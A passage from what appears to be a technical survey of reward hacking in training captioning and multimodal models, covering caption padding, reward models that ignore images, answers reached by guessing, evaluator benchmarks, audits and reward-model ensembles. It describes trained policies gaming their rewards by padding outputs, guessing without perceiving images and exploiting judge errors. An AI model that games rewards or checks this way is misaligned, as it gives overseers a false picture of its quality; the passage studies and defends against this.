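Length grows for the same reason. In the video experiments, without a length term in the reward, captions grew so long that more than 30% exceeded the maximum length and were cut off. Yang and colleagues therefore added a term that is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens, falls linearly to 0 at 3,072, and stays at 0 for longer captions. With this term, caption length stabilized, scores on the video benchmarks were about the same, and generating captions during training was about 9% faster.

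The length term prevents only extreme padding. A caption of 2,000 tokens, well over a thousand words in English, gets the same length reward as one of 200, so the term doesn't penalize extra details below the limit. The limit applies equally to true and false details.

On an image-captioning test, CapRL's method raised a coverage score from 59.3 to 73.7 and a factuality score from 79.3 to 80.5. If the factuality score is the share of a caption's claims that are true, that share rose slightly, but the captions also made more claims, so the number of false claims can still rise. A caption with 20 claims at the old rate would contain about four false ones, and a caption with 40 claims at the new rate would contain about eight. Such captions are more useful for finding a particular fact but less suitable when every statement must be true.

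Accuracy also fell for video. On the Dream-1K benchmark, the share of reference details that the captions included rose from 33.4% to 45.4%, but the share of the captions' details that the benchmark's judge accepted fell from 89.4% to 82.3%. The latter share fell by about 10 points on two parts of the CaReBench benchmark. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to valid details missing from the references and partly to more frequent small errors, including occasional invented details. On Dream-1K, they had already written denser references and told the judge to accept plausible details missing from them, so incomplete references are unlikely to explain the whole drop there.

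### Separate rewards for completeness and correctness

In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a caption's completeness as the share of the image's facts that it includes, and its correctness as the share of the caption's facts that are true of the image. The question-answering reward measures only completeness. When they trained on that reward alone, it kept rising while correctness dropped markedly in the later stages of training.

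They also tested CapRL's captioner for invented content by having vision-language models check each caption claim by claim. The captioner averaged 66.9, compared with 67.8 for the same model before CapRL training, and scored lower on seven of the nine datasets. The drop is small, and the factuality score in the earlier test rose by a similar amount, so neither result suggests that CapRL made individual claims much more or less reliable.

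Their own method adds a correctness reward. A program splits each caption into as many as five short claims, and a judge looks at the image and scores each claim between 0 and 1. The total reward is

0.05 × completeness + 0.95 × correctness.

The heavy weight on correctness need not lead to captions with very little detail. Most claims are true, so captions for the same image often have nearly equal correctness scores. When correctness scores tie, GRPO still divides by the spread of the scores, which gives completeness full weight.

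Tang and colleagues also used four vision-language models instead of one to write the questions, and discarded questions that were too similar. They trained a 2-billion-parameter captioner, Qwen3-VL-2B, with each reward alone and with both. In the table, completeness is the percentage of questions that a reader could answer from the captions.

| Reward | ChartQA: completeness | ChartQA: correctness | OCRBench: completeness | OCRBench: correctness |
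|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

The correctness reward alone lowered completeness by almost 10 points on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. A caption that makes only a few safe claims can score well on correctness, much as short summaries score well on factual consistency. The combined reward improved all four scores. This table is weaker evidence against the completeness reward than the training curves are, because that reward slightly raised correctness on ChartQA and lowered it by only 0.4 points on OCRBench.

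Across all nine datasets in the test for invented content, the final captioner averaged 70.6, 0.4 points above the model before training. It beat CapRL's captioner on every overall measure, but it started from a newer and better model. When a 32-billion-parameter judge compared each captioner with three others, CapRL's training raised its captioner's score by about 24 points, while the new method raised its own by 5. Because CapRL started from a weaker model, which had more room to improve, neither its larger gain nor its lower scores in the paper's direct comparison show which reward is better.

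The correctness reward also brings back a vision-language judge, the kind of evaluator that CapRL was designed to avoid. This judge has an easier task, because it checks one short claim at a time instead of grading a whole page, and self-praise contains no fact for it to confirm. But the judge is Qwen3-VL-2B, the model that the captioner was trained from. If that model mistakes a glass for a plastic cup, the captioner may write "plastic cup" and the judge may confirm it.

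## Multimodal language models whose evaluators neglect the image

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and replies in text. Whether a reply is correct depends on the image. If a user asks what the man in a photograph is holding, "an umbrella" and "a walking stick" read equally well, and a reader has to look at the photograph to tell which is correct. In this setting, a hallucination is a claim that the image does not support.

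Much of what predicts a rater's choice is in the text. Raters tend to prefer replies that are fluent, complete and on topic, and the way researchers build a dataset can leave further clues in the wording. A reward model can use these features as shortcuts and match most of the choices without the image. A policy trained on such a model's scores gets the same reward for a plausible invention as for a detail that is in the picture. An evaluator that receives the image may still not use it. CapRL's two caption judges both received the image, and training on their scores still led to padded or nearly empty captions.

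### Reward models that hardly need the picture

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested how much reward models depend on images by removing the images. They used three public datasets of comparisons between replies. In VLFeedback, the largest, GPT-4V judged four replies to each of about 79,000 instructions. In POVID, the rejected replies are good answers with hallucinations inserted. For RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's replies, and the corrected version became the preferred one.

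The researchers trained three copies of InternVL2-8B, a public vision-language model, as reward models, each on a different dataset. They tested each one on held-out pairs from all three datasets. On average, the reward models picked the preferred reply 91.4% of the time on pairs from their own dataset and 68.1% of the time on pairs from the other two, where guessing would give 50%.

Removing every image from both training and testing lowered the reward models' average accuracy by only 1.2 points on test data similar to the training data. On POVID, the text-only model still picked the preferred reply in 99.5% of pairs. Reward models trained with images lost 2.8 points when tested without them. High accuracy on these test sets is therefore almost no evidence that a reward model has learned to compare a reply with an image.

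The drop on unfamiliar data was largest for the model trained on POVID, which was right on every POVID pair but on only 47.8% of RLHF-V pairs. The two datasets may contain opposite clues about which reply is preferred. The edited reply is the worse one in POVID and the better one in RLHF-V, and the preferred reply is longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs but 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. However, the model trained on RLHF-V was right on 75% of POVID pairs, so reversed clues can't fully explain the results. Length also isn't the only clue, because text-only models remained accurate on familiar pairs after the researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected replies.

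More data of the same kind barely improved accuracy. A reward model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions was right on 78.8% of pairs from the other two datasets, and one trained on all 79,000 was right on 79.3%.

### When the text points the wrong way

To estimate how much text-only shortcuts contribute to the errors on unfamiliar data, Li and colleagues define a measure called shortcut-failure degradation:

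1. Train a text-only reward model on the same comparisons as the ordinary one.
2. Use it to split an unfamiliar test set into pairs it gets right and pairs it gets wrong.
3. Measure the ordinary model's accuracy on each part, with images, and subtract the second figure from the first.

Suppose the text-only model gets 60 of 100 pairs right. If the ordinary model gets 54 of those 60 right (90%) but only 20 of the other 40 (50%), the degradation is 40 points. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the ordinary model would do about equally well on both groups, and the degradation would be close to zero. Across the six combinations of training and test data, the measured degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

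The two models fail on many of the same pairs, but shortcuts are only one possible reason. Some pairs are difficult or mislabelled, and any two evaluators would tend to miss those. Some text features are also legitimate reasons to prefer a reply, such as whether it answers the question. Part of the 39.5 points is therefore probably unrelated to neglect of the image.

In POVID, inserting a hallucination often meant adding a descriptive detail that the question hadn't asked for. For example, if the question is what colour a bus is, the good answer is "The bus is red", and the altered one is "The bus is red, and a cyclist is waiting beside it", although the picture contains no cyclist. A reward model should check the picture for a cyclist, but it can also rank this pair, and much of the dataset, correctly through a shortcut, by marking down any detail the question didn't ask for. When the researchers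 slightly reworded both replies in a pair of this kind, neither the ordinary reward model nor the text-only one gave the correct reply the higher score.

A policy trained on that reward model would learn to leave out extra details, whether true or false, so it might hallucinate less, but only because it would make fewer claims.

Visual features may also be harder for the network to use than text. Dividing each picture into more pieces, which gives the reward model finer detail, improved accuracy on unfamiliar data for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but going from six pieces to twelve barely reduced the degradation. The part of the network that processes images also stayed frozen during training, so the reward models could not adapt their visual features to the task.

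### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

The same paper uses the text-only model to fix the problem. Its method trains two copies of a reward model side by side and uses one to set how much weight each comparison gets in training the other.

1. One copy trains on the comparisons with images, and the other trains on them without images.
2. For each pair, compute the Bradley-Terry loss of both copies. Write L for the loss with the image and Lₜ for the loss without it.
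3. Compute a weight, Lₜ / (L + Lₜ).
4. Multiply the loss of the copy with images by this weight. Treat the weight as a fixed number, so that training can't lower the loss by changing the weight itself.
5. After training, discard the text-only copy.

If the text-only copy gives the preferred reply in a pair a 95% chance of winning and the copy with images gives it 90%, the losses are 0.05 and 0.11, and the weight is 0.33. If the two copies give the preferred reply in another pair 20% and 60%, respectively, the losses are 1.61 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.76. The second pair, which the text-only copy gets wrong, counts 2.3 times as much as the first.

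Weighting by the text-only loss alone would give a large weight to a mislabelled pair whose recorded choice neither copy can predict. Dividing by both losses avoids this, because the two losses are similar for such a pair and its weight is about one half.

Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six combinations. Smaller reward models also improved on unfamiliar data, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion, compared with 10.4 at 8 billion.

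Reweighting can only emphasise evidence that the dataset already contains. If the better response in almost every pair can be identified from the text alone, as in POVID, the model has very few pairs from which to learn to use the image. Even after reweighting, the reward models were wrong on more than one in five unfamiliar pairs.

### Captions as evidence for the reward model

An earlier fix gave the evaluator a written description of the image. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe LLaVA-RLHF, which they present as the first large multimodal model trained with RLHF. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons and told the raters to choose the reply with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if neither reply had any. Even so, the reward model trained on those comparisons sometimes failed to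 detect hallucinations in the policy's replies.

They then gave the reward model extra text about each image, both when training it and when using it to score replies. This text consisted of five human captions for photographs from COCO, and three human-written explanations of the answer for some questions that required reasoning. If a reply mentions a cat and all five captions describe a dog, the reward model can find the conflict by comparing texts, which is easier for it than examining the photograph. The researchers also penalised length and wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

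The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter policies, two of which were trained with RLHF using a 13-billion-parameter reward model. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates general replies about images. MMHal-Bench consists of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects are present. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE |
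|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 81.0 | 1.3 | 76.0 |
| Better examples to imitate | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| The same, then ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| The same, then RLHF with added facts | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

Ordinary RLHF greatly raised GPT-4's ratings of the replies but did not reduce hallucination. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy raising its score by writing longer replies. With the added facts, the MMHal-Bench score rose by 0.3. Imitating better examples had already raised it by 0.5, so most of the total improvement came before any reward model was used.

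The last row also doesn't isolate the effect of the captions, because the method included the penalties for length and wrong answers. If longer replies were the problem, the length penalty alone might account for much of the gain. Sun and colleagues note that short or evasive replies can get high scores on the benchmark, so they recommend using it alongside LLaVA-Bench.

The paper offers one example as evidence of greater helpfulness, but the example also shows how a longer reply can go wrong. When asked where a photograph was taken, the model before RLHF answered that it was at the Houston airport. After RLHF, the model placed it in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and said that a large sign gave the airport's name. The reference answer mentions only a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas". If that is all the sign says, it doesn't identify the airport, because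 Houston has more than one, and the model's claim about the sign is a hallucination.

Captions only help a reward model check what they describe. Five short captions usually cover the main objects, so they can't confirm or refute a claim about a sign in the background. The reward model may also penalize true details that the captions omit. The method also needs human-written text for every training image.

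### Correct answers from misread pictures

Many developers of multimodal reasoning models avoid learned evaluators by training on questions with known answers and using a rule to check only the final answer. In their survey, Wang and colleagues treat this narrow check as a separate source of failure. Because it does not cover the steps before the answer, a model can exploit it through what they call perception bypass, reaching an answer without analyzing the image.

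*SophiaVL-R1* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a right answer reached from a misread picture. The question showed a parallelogram with one side labelled 3y − 8 and the opposite side labelled 10. Opposite sides are equal, so y is 6. In one reply, the model treated the length 3y − 8 as an angle, set it equal to 59 and got y = 22.33. None of the four options was close to that, so it chose 6. A rule that checks only the final answer gives this reply the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

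A model can earn more reward by guessing than by looking at the image. Suppose a set of questions asks how many legs a stool has, and 70% of the stools have four. A policy that always answers "four" earns an average reward of 0.7, while one that counts the legs but miscounts 40% of the time earns 0.6. Training favours the guess, and a more accurate checker wouldn't help, because the checker already makes no mistakes. The developer has to change the questions or reward something besides the answer.

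Rules can also use bounding boxes, which are rectangles around objects in a picture. A formula measures how well the policy's box overlaps one a person drew. This tests whether the policy can locate an object, but a policy could draw the right box and still reason from the text. That fault would again come from what the rule leaves out, not from a learned score.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, sorted a vision-language model's failures on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, into perception errors and reasoning errors. After GRPO training with a rule that scored only the answer, the model made far fewer reasoning errors, but the number of perception errors hardly changed.

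The researchers conclude that the model learns plausible reasoning built on misread images because such reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. Their count covers only failures, so it supports the narrower conclusion that the training did little to improve the model's reading of images. To show that training rewards misreading, they would need to count correct answers that rest on perception errors, before and after training.

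### Rewarding what the model sees

To train perception directly, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn each training problem into a checklist of short questions about the image, such as a label or a count, with answers that a rule can check. Their method is called PEARL. The policy answers the whole checklist several times, and its average score, between 0 and 1, affects training in three ways:

1. The checklist scores provide a reward of their own, with a weight of 0.1.
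2. If the average is 0, training skips the reasoning problem for that image.
3. Otherwise, the advantages of the reasoning replies are multiplied by the average or by 0.5, whichever is smaller.

The second step, which the paper calls a fidelity gate, is easy to pass. With five attempts at a four-question checklist, the policy needs only one correct answer out of twenty, though the third step then reduces the reasoning update to a twentieth of its usual size. More importantly, every reasoning reply about an image gets the same multiplier. If the policy reads the diagram in one reply and guesses the same answer in another, both replies are reinforced equally. PEARL trains the policy to perceive images and makes it learn less from those it perceives badly, but it doesn't detect when the policy ignored the image in a particular reply.

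PEARL nevertheless improved results. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.1 over six benchmarks before training, 44.2 with ordinary GRPO and 47.9 with PEARL. The checklist reward accounted for 1.6 of the 3.7 points that PEARL gained over GRPO. Changing the data filtering and removing the KL penalty added 0.9, and the skipping and multiplying steps added the remaining 1.2. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary GRPO lowered the average from 62.0 to 61.1, while PEARL raised it to 63.5.

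Training worked better with questions tied to the problem than with a longer checklist that covered the image broadly. With the longer checklist, generated from a detailed description of each image, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged only 45.5.

In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the policy to check its own descriptions. The policy first describes the image, then reasons and answers the question. In a second pass, the same model receives only the question and the description. If it reaches the correct answer, the description earns a reward. This resembles CapRL's question-answering reward, except that the policy itself answers from the description.

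An uninformative description can still earn this reward. For example, a model can say that a ripe banana is yellow even if the description is empty. Filtering out such questions, as CapRL does, would help. The policy could also write its intended answer into the description, and the second pass would then only have to copy it.

Vision-SR1's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2 over seven benchmarks, compared with 50.7 for answer-only training on the same data. On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, it scored 68.9 against 66.6. These gains are modest, and it is unclear how much of them comes from less guessing. The researchers measured guessing with a language shortcut rate, the share of all questions that the policy answers correctly even though its image description is insufficient. A description counts as sufficient if Gemini 2.5 Flash can answer the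 question from it.

With the visual reward, the reported average rate fell from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's small drop depends on how the benchmarks are averaged. Its rate rose on three of the seven benchmarks, fell on three and stayed the same on one, and the unweighted mean is 8.7% with or without the visual reward. The measure is also indirect, because a policy may leave a detail of the image out of its description but still use it in its reasoning, and Gemini may guess the answer from the question.

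Zhang and colleagues' comparison is mixed too. At 3 billion parameters, Vision-SR1 averaged 37.2 against 34.8 for ordinary GRPO, but at 7 billion it averaged 42.1 against 44.2. The two models may have trained on different data, so the lower score at 7 billion doesn't show that the visual reward failed.

### A learned score for reasoning

Fan and colleagues instead added a learned evaluator to the answer-only rule. They collected replies from a 7-billion-parameter policy during GRPO training and had Qwen2.5-VL-72B score the reasoning in each, regardless of the final answer. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to reproduce about 157,000 of those scores. In the parallelogram example, the reply that misread the diagram got 0.2 for its reasoning, and a sound one got 0.9.

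The scoring instructions cover logic, correct methods, errors, consistent language and repetition. None directly addresses whether the claims match the image, although a misread diagram can count as an error. Some scores were plainly wrong. On one text-only arithmetic problem, a reply with an obvious mistake scored 0.7, higher than a reply with the correct answer.

Fan and colleagues therefore added two safeguards. They compare the average reasoning score of replies with correct answers, μc, with that of replies with wrong answers, μw. If the wrong replies have the higher average, they multiply the reasoning scores by

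e^(μc − μw).

For example, averages of 0.5 and 0.8 give a factor of 0.74. The weight of the reasoning scores also decreases gradually, to about 37% of its starting value by the end of training.

The policy trained on the learned evaluator's scores without either safeguard did worse than ordinary GRPO on five of seven benchmarks, including MathVista, where it scored 67.4 against 69.9. With both safeguards, the policy beat ordinary GRPO on all seven and scored 71.3 on MathVista. The answer rule was the same in every run, so the added evaluator can explain the losses. But the experiment did not test whether the policy had begun to ignore images, so it is evidence of an unreliable learned reward and not specifically of image neglect.

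The safeguards have two gaps. First, reasoning scores lie between 0 and 1, so the trust factor can't fall below 0.37, even if the evaluator gives every wrong reply a 1 and every correct reply a 0. Second, on questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong, only the reasoning scores differ within a group. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels both the trust factor and the gradual reduction.

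### What evaluator benchmarks predict

VL-RewardBench is a multimodal counterpart of text benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, and tests whether an evaluator picks the better of two replies about an image. Fan and colleagues report these results, in percent:

| Evaluator | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SophiaVL-R1's reasoning evaluator (3B) | 45.4 | 46.8 | 54.4 | 48.6 |
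| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 34.4 | 42.1 | 51.5 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 34.5 | 58.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 39.5 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so all four evaluators did worse than chance overall. The lowest score in the table, 32.8%, was on hallucination, where the evaluators must compare a claim with the picture. All four are old by late 2026 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a current judge would do.

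In one comparison, the evaluator with the higher benchmark score produced the better policy. With both safeguards in place, the policy trained with the 48.6% evaluator beat the one trained with the untrained 43.1% evaluator on all seven benchmarks. But two evaluators are too few to establish a trend. The better evaluator had also learned from replies by the same kind of policy it was used to train, which could have helped regardless of its benchmark score.

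Li and colleagues' three reward models allow a slightly broader comparison. They used each one to pick the best of 64 replies from InternVL2-8B to each prompt. GPT-4o then graded the selected replies on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, on LLaVA-Bench, and on a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge receives the image. The accuracy columns are for the ordinary reward models, and the arrows go from their results to those of the reweighted versions.

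| Reward model's training data | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | – | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 79.3% | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 71.3% | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |
| POVID | 100.0% | 53.9% | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |

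The ordinary POVID model had perfect accuracy on familiar pairs, but on LLaVA-Bench the replies it selected were worse than replies drawn without selection. Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs was a better guide to performance. Ranking the three ordinary models by it gave the same order as their results on LLaVA-Bench and the hallucination test, though not on MM-Vet. Reweighting improved the results of all three models on all three tests, and the replies that each reweighted model selected were better than unselected replies on every test.

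These comparisons test only selection, on three datasets and with one family of reward models. They don't show that a multimodal benchmark score predicts what happens when a policy trains against the evaluator for thousands of updates. SophiaVL-R1 gives a reason to doubt that it does. The same evaluator, with the same VL-RewardBench score, made the policy worse than ordinary GRPO on most tests in one run and better on all of them in another, depending on how the researchers combined the evaluator's scores with the rule-based answer reward.

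## Testing and repairing evaluators

Neither an evaluator's benchmark score nor the reward during training settles whether a policy trained on that evaluator has improved. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the reward can be, using a task in which a program can calculate true quality. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model then has to explain each decision by citing the features behind it. Only 124,416 combinations of feature values are possible, so a program can work out which features mattered and score every explanation.

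One training reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so an explanation could pass by citing nearly everything. An explanation that cites eight features, including the only three that matter, gets full marks, although its true score, which combines precision and recall, is about 0.55. After 150 training steps, the average reward on rule sets the model had never trained on was 0.94, but true quality on the same problems had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67.

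Held-out prompts don't reveal the problem, because padding carries over to new cases as easily as a real skill does.

### Checking the trained policy

The most direct check is a blind comparison, in which people see an output from the trained policy and one from the reference policy in random order. The sample needs to be fairly large. In 400 independent comparisons, a policy that is no better than the reference will win more than 55% about one time in forty. The raters also need enough time and material to find errors, or they will repeat the mistake that the reward model learned from its own raters.

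Evaluators can prefer an output just because it is longer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that evaluations now widely control for length for this reason. If a policy wins 60% of all comparisons but only 50% of those between outputs of similar length, length probably explains its advantage, though someone still has to judge whether the extra text is useful.

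The same survey measures overoptimisation as the gap between the training evaluator's score and that of a reference evaluator kept out of training. The two scores need a common scale, so a developer can rescale both so that the reference policy's outputs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If training then raises the training evaluator's score by 2 and the reference evaluator's by only 0.2, most of the apparent improvement is specific to the training evaluator. The reference evaluator should be built on a different pretrained model and trained on different comparisons, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models inherit errors from pretraining. Even that may not be enough, because three outside evaluators in the Pref-GRPO experiments all preferred the oversaturated images.

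Reading the highest-scoring outputs takes little effort and can reveal the exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, a pattern a reader would soon notice. If one in twenty of the top outputs has such a fault, a sample of 60 contains at least one example 95% of the time. Counting distinct answers and repeated openings also helps, because an exploit that works on many prompts makes the outputs more alike. The same paper found that responses that exploited the reward model produced different patterns of similarity inside the policy network than normal responses did, but it illustrates this with only eight of each.

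The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds adversarial prompts and calibration checks to the list. When a well-calibrated reward model predicts a 90% chance that people will prefer one output to another, they do so about 90% of the time. Developers should also run this check on the trained policy's outputs, since a model that is well calibrated on its original comparisons can still be badly wrong on those outputs.

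### Testing an evaluator before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested their rewards before any training. For 60 cases, they wrote explanations with known defects, including padded, incomplete and wrong ones. They then measured selection error, the probability that a reward scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. True quality before training was 0.73.

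| Training reward | Selection error | Reward after training | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0% | same as true quality | 0.87 |
| Cited features settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Cited features include those that matter | 13.2% | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Decision is correct | 50.4% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The reward that checked only the decision made the most selection errors, but it gave almost every explanation full marks, so the policy had little to learn from and barely changed. The second and third rewards did more damage because they overrated a kind of output that the policy could easily produce. A useful audit therefore records the direction of the errors as well as their number, and a short trial run shows whether the scores still vary.

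In ten repeat runs with other models and settings, training on the second reward always ended with lower true quality than training on the exact score. The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven runs. The size of the harm did not replicate, so the audit can indicate the risk of a type of failure but not its severity.

The method also works for tasks without an exact answer if people build the test cases. For image captions, they could take an accurate caption and write versions that add an invented object, leave out a real one or include a paragraph of padding, then check that the evaluator ranks the original first. This tests only for errors that people thought to include.

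### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Public benchmarks apply the same idea on a larger scale. Developers use them to choose evaluators without training a policy on each one, but early results were discouraging. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and equally accurate reward models produced policies that performed differently.

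*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark, built mostly from real user prompts that no earlier test had used. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the evaluator has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores predicted their results on this task well, with a correlation of 0.87.

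The results were different for training. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. In the table, "lineage" means the model from which developers built each reward model. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
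|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, familiar prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, deliberately bad (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, other prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct lineage (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models but did not predict how the rest would rank after PPO. Among the nine in the first row, a 19-point difference in benchmark score corresponded to almost no difference in PPO results. The three highest-scoring models were the best for selection but among the worst for training. Across the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result was about −0.72, mainly because the high scorers came from a different lineage or had been trained on different prompts.

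Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the top model itself. For detecting errors, however, a checker from a different lineage is preferable, because one from the same lineage may miss the same errors as the training evaluator. The experiment also provides little evidence about overoptimisation, because the researchers report each run's best intermediate checkpoint, which hides any later fall in quality.

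*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has a narrower purpose, testing whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, but its rankings did not clearly predict downstream results. They had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, better than either of the two other benchmarks compared. The six correlations for the three benchmarks all match multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the comparison covered only six reward models. With so few, neither correlation would be clearly different from zero.

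### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judges that explain their verdicts can also be tested on their explanations. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two judges with nearly the same accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%), and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

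A judge can reach the right verdict for an unsound reason. In the paper's example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points. On RewardBench 2, 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 36.7% of RRM-32B's.

Lai and colleagues then counted a verdict as correct only if its reason was also sound. On RewardBench 2, this measure correlated with policy performance at 0.92, compared with 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Much of that gap seems to come from the collapsed run. For the other six judges, the correlations are about 0.81 and 0.66, a difference too small to be reliable with so few judges. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and checked the judges' reasons against them, so the measure partly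 reflects agreement with that model.

The researchers also used the measure to train judges, rewarding a verdict only when both it and its reason were right. Policies trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge of this kind averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 when the judge was trained on verdicts alone. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the averages were 61.7 and 59.4. The smaller judge therefore matched the larger one trained on verdicts alone, although its training needed a 120-billion-parameter model to check the reasons.

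Those averages need careful interpretation because the largest gains were on WildBench and Arena-Hard, which are graded by language models that may share the judges' preferences. On AIME 2025, a mathematics test, and GPQA, a science test, none of these policies beat their starting model.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the results, in the hope that an output that exploits one model will not exploit the others. Suppose three reward models score three outputs as follows.

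| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Fools one model | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Exploits a shared error | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The output that exploits an error in only one model has a higher mean score than the good answer but a lower minimum score. The output that exploits a shared error scores higher on both measures, and because all the models make the same error, no way of combining their scores can reveal it.

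Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used Gao and colleagues' gold-reward set-up to test three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble's reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, but that every member shared some faults. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained with different random seeds than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

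*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the three rules are versions of one formula. It treats an output's reward as uncertain and imagines an adversary who shifts probability towards the low scores, but pays a cost in KL divergence for doing so. The resulting reward is

−β · log(average of e^(−score/β)).

β sets the size of the adversary's penalty. When β is very large, the adversary can do nothing and the formula gives the mean of the possible scores. As β approaches zero, it gives their minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β).

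With β at 1, the formula ranks the good answer (1.0) above the output that fools one model (0.5). The variance rule gives that output −0.3, which is lower than any of the three models scored it. The rule overstates the uncertainty because the output's scores are far from normally distributed. Variance is also hard to estimate from a few models, and with five the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. The paper explains what each rule assumes but has no experiments to show which works best.

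All these rules depend on disagreement being a sign of error, but the link may be weak. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their errors. They attributed this partly to fine-tuning all the ensemble members from the same language model.

Adding models to an ensemble reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 1. One model's total error has a standard deviation of 1.12. Averaging five models reduces it to 0.67, but no number of models can bring it below 0.5. The averaging theorem from Monteiro Paes and colleagues assumes there is no shared part.

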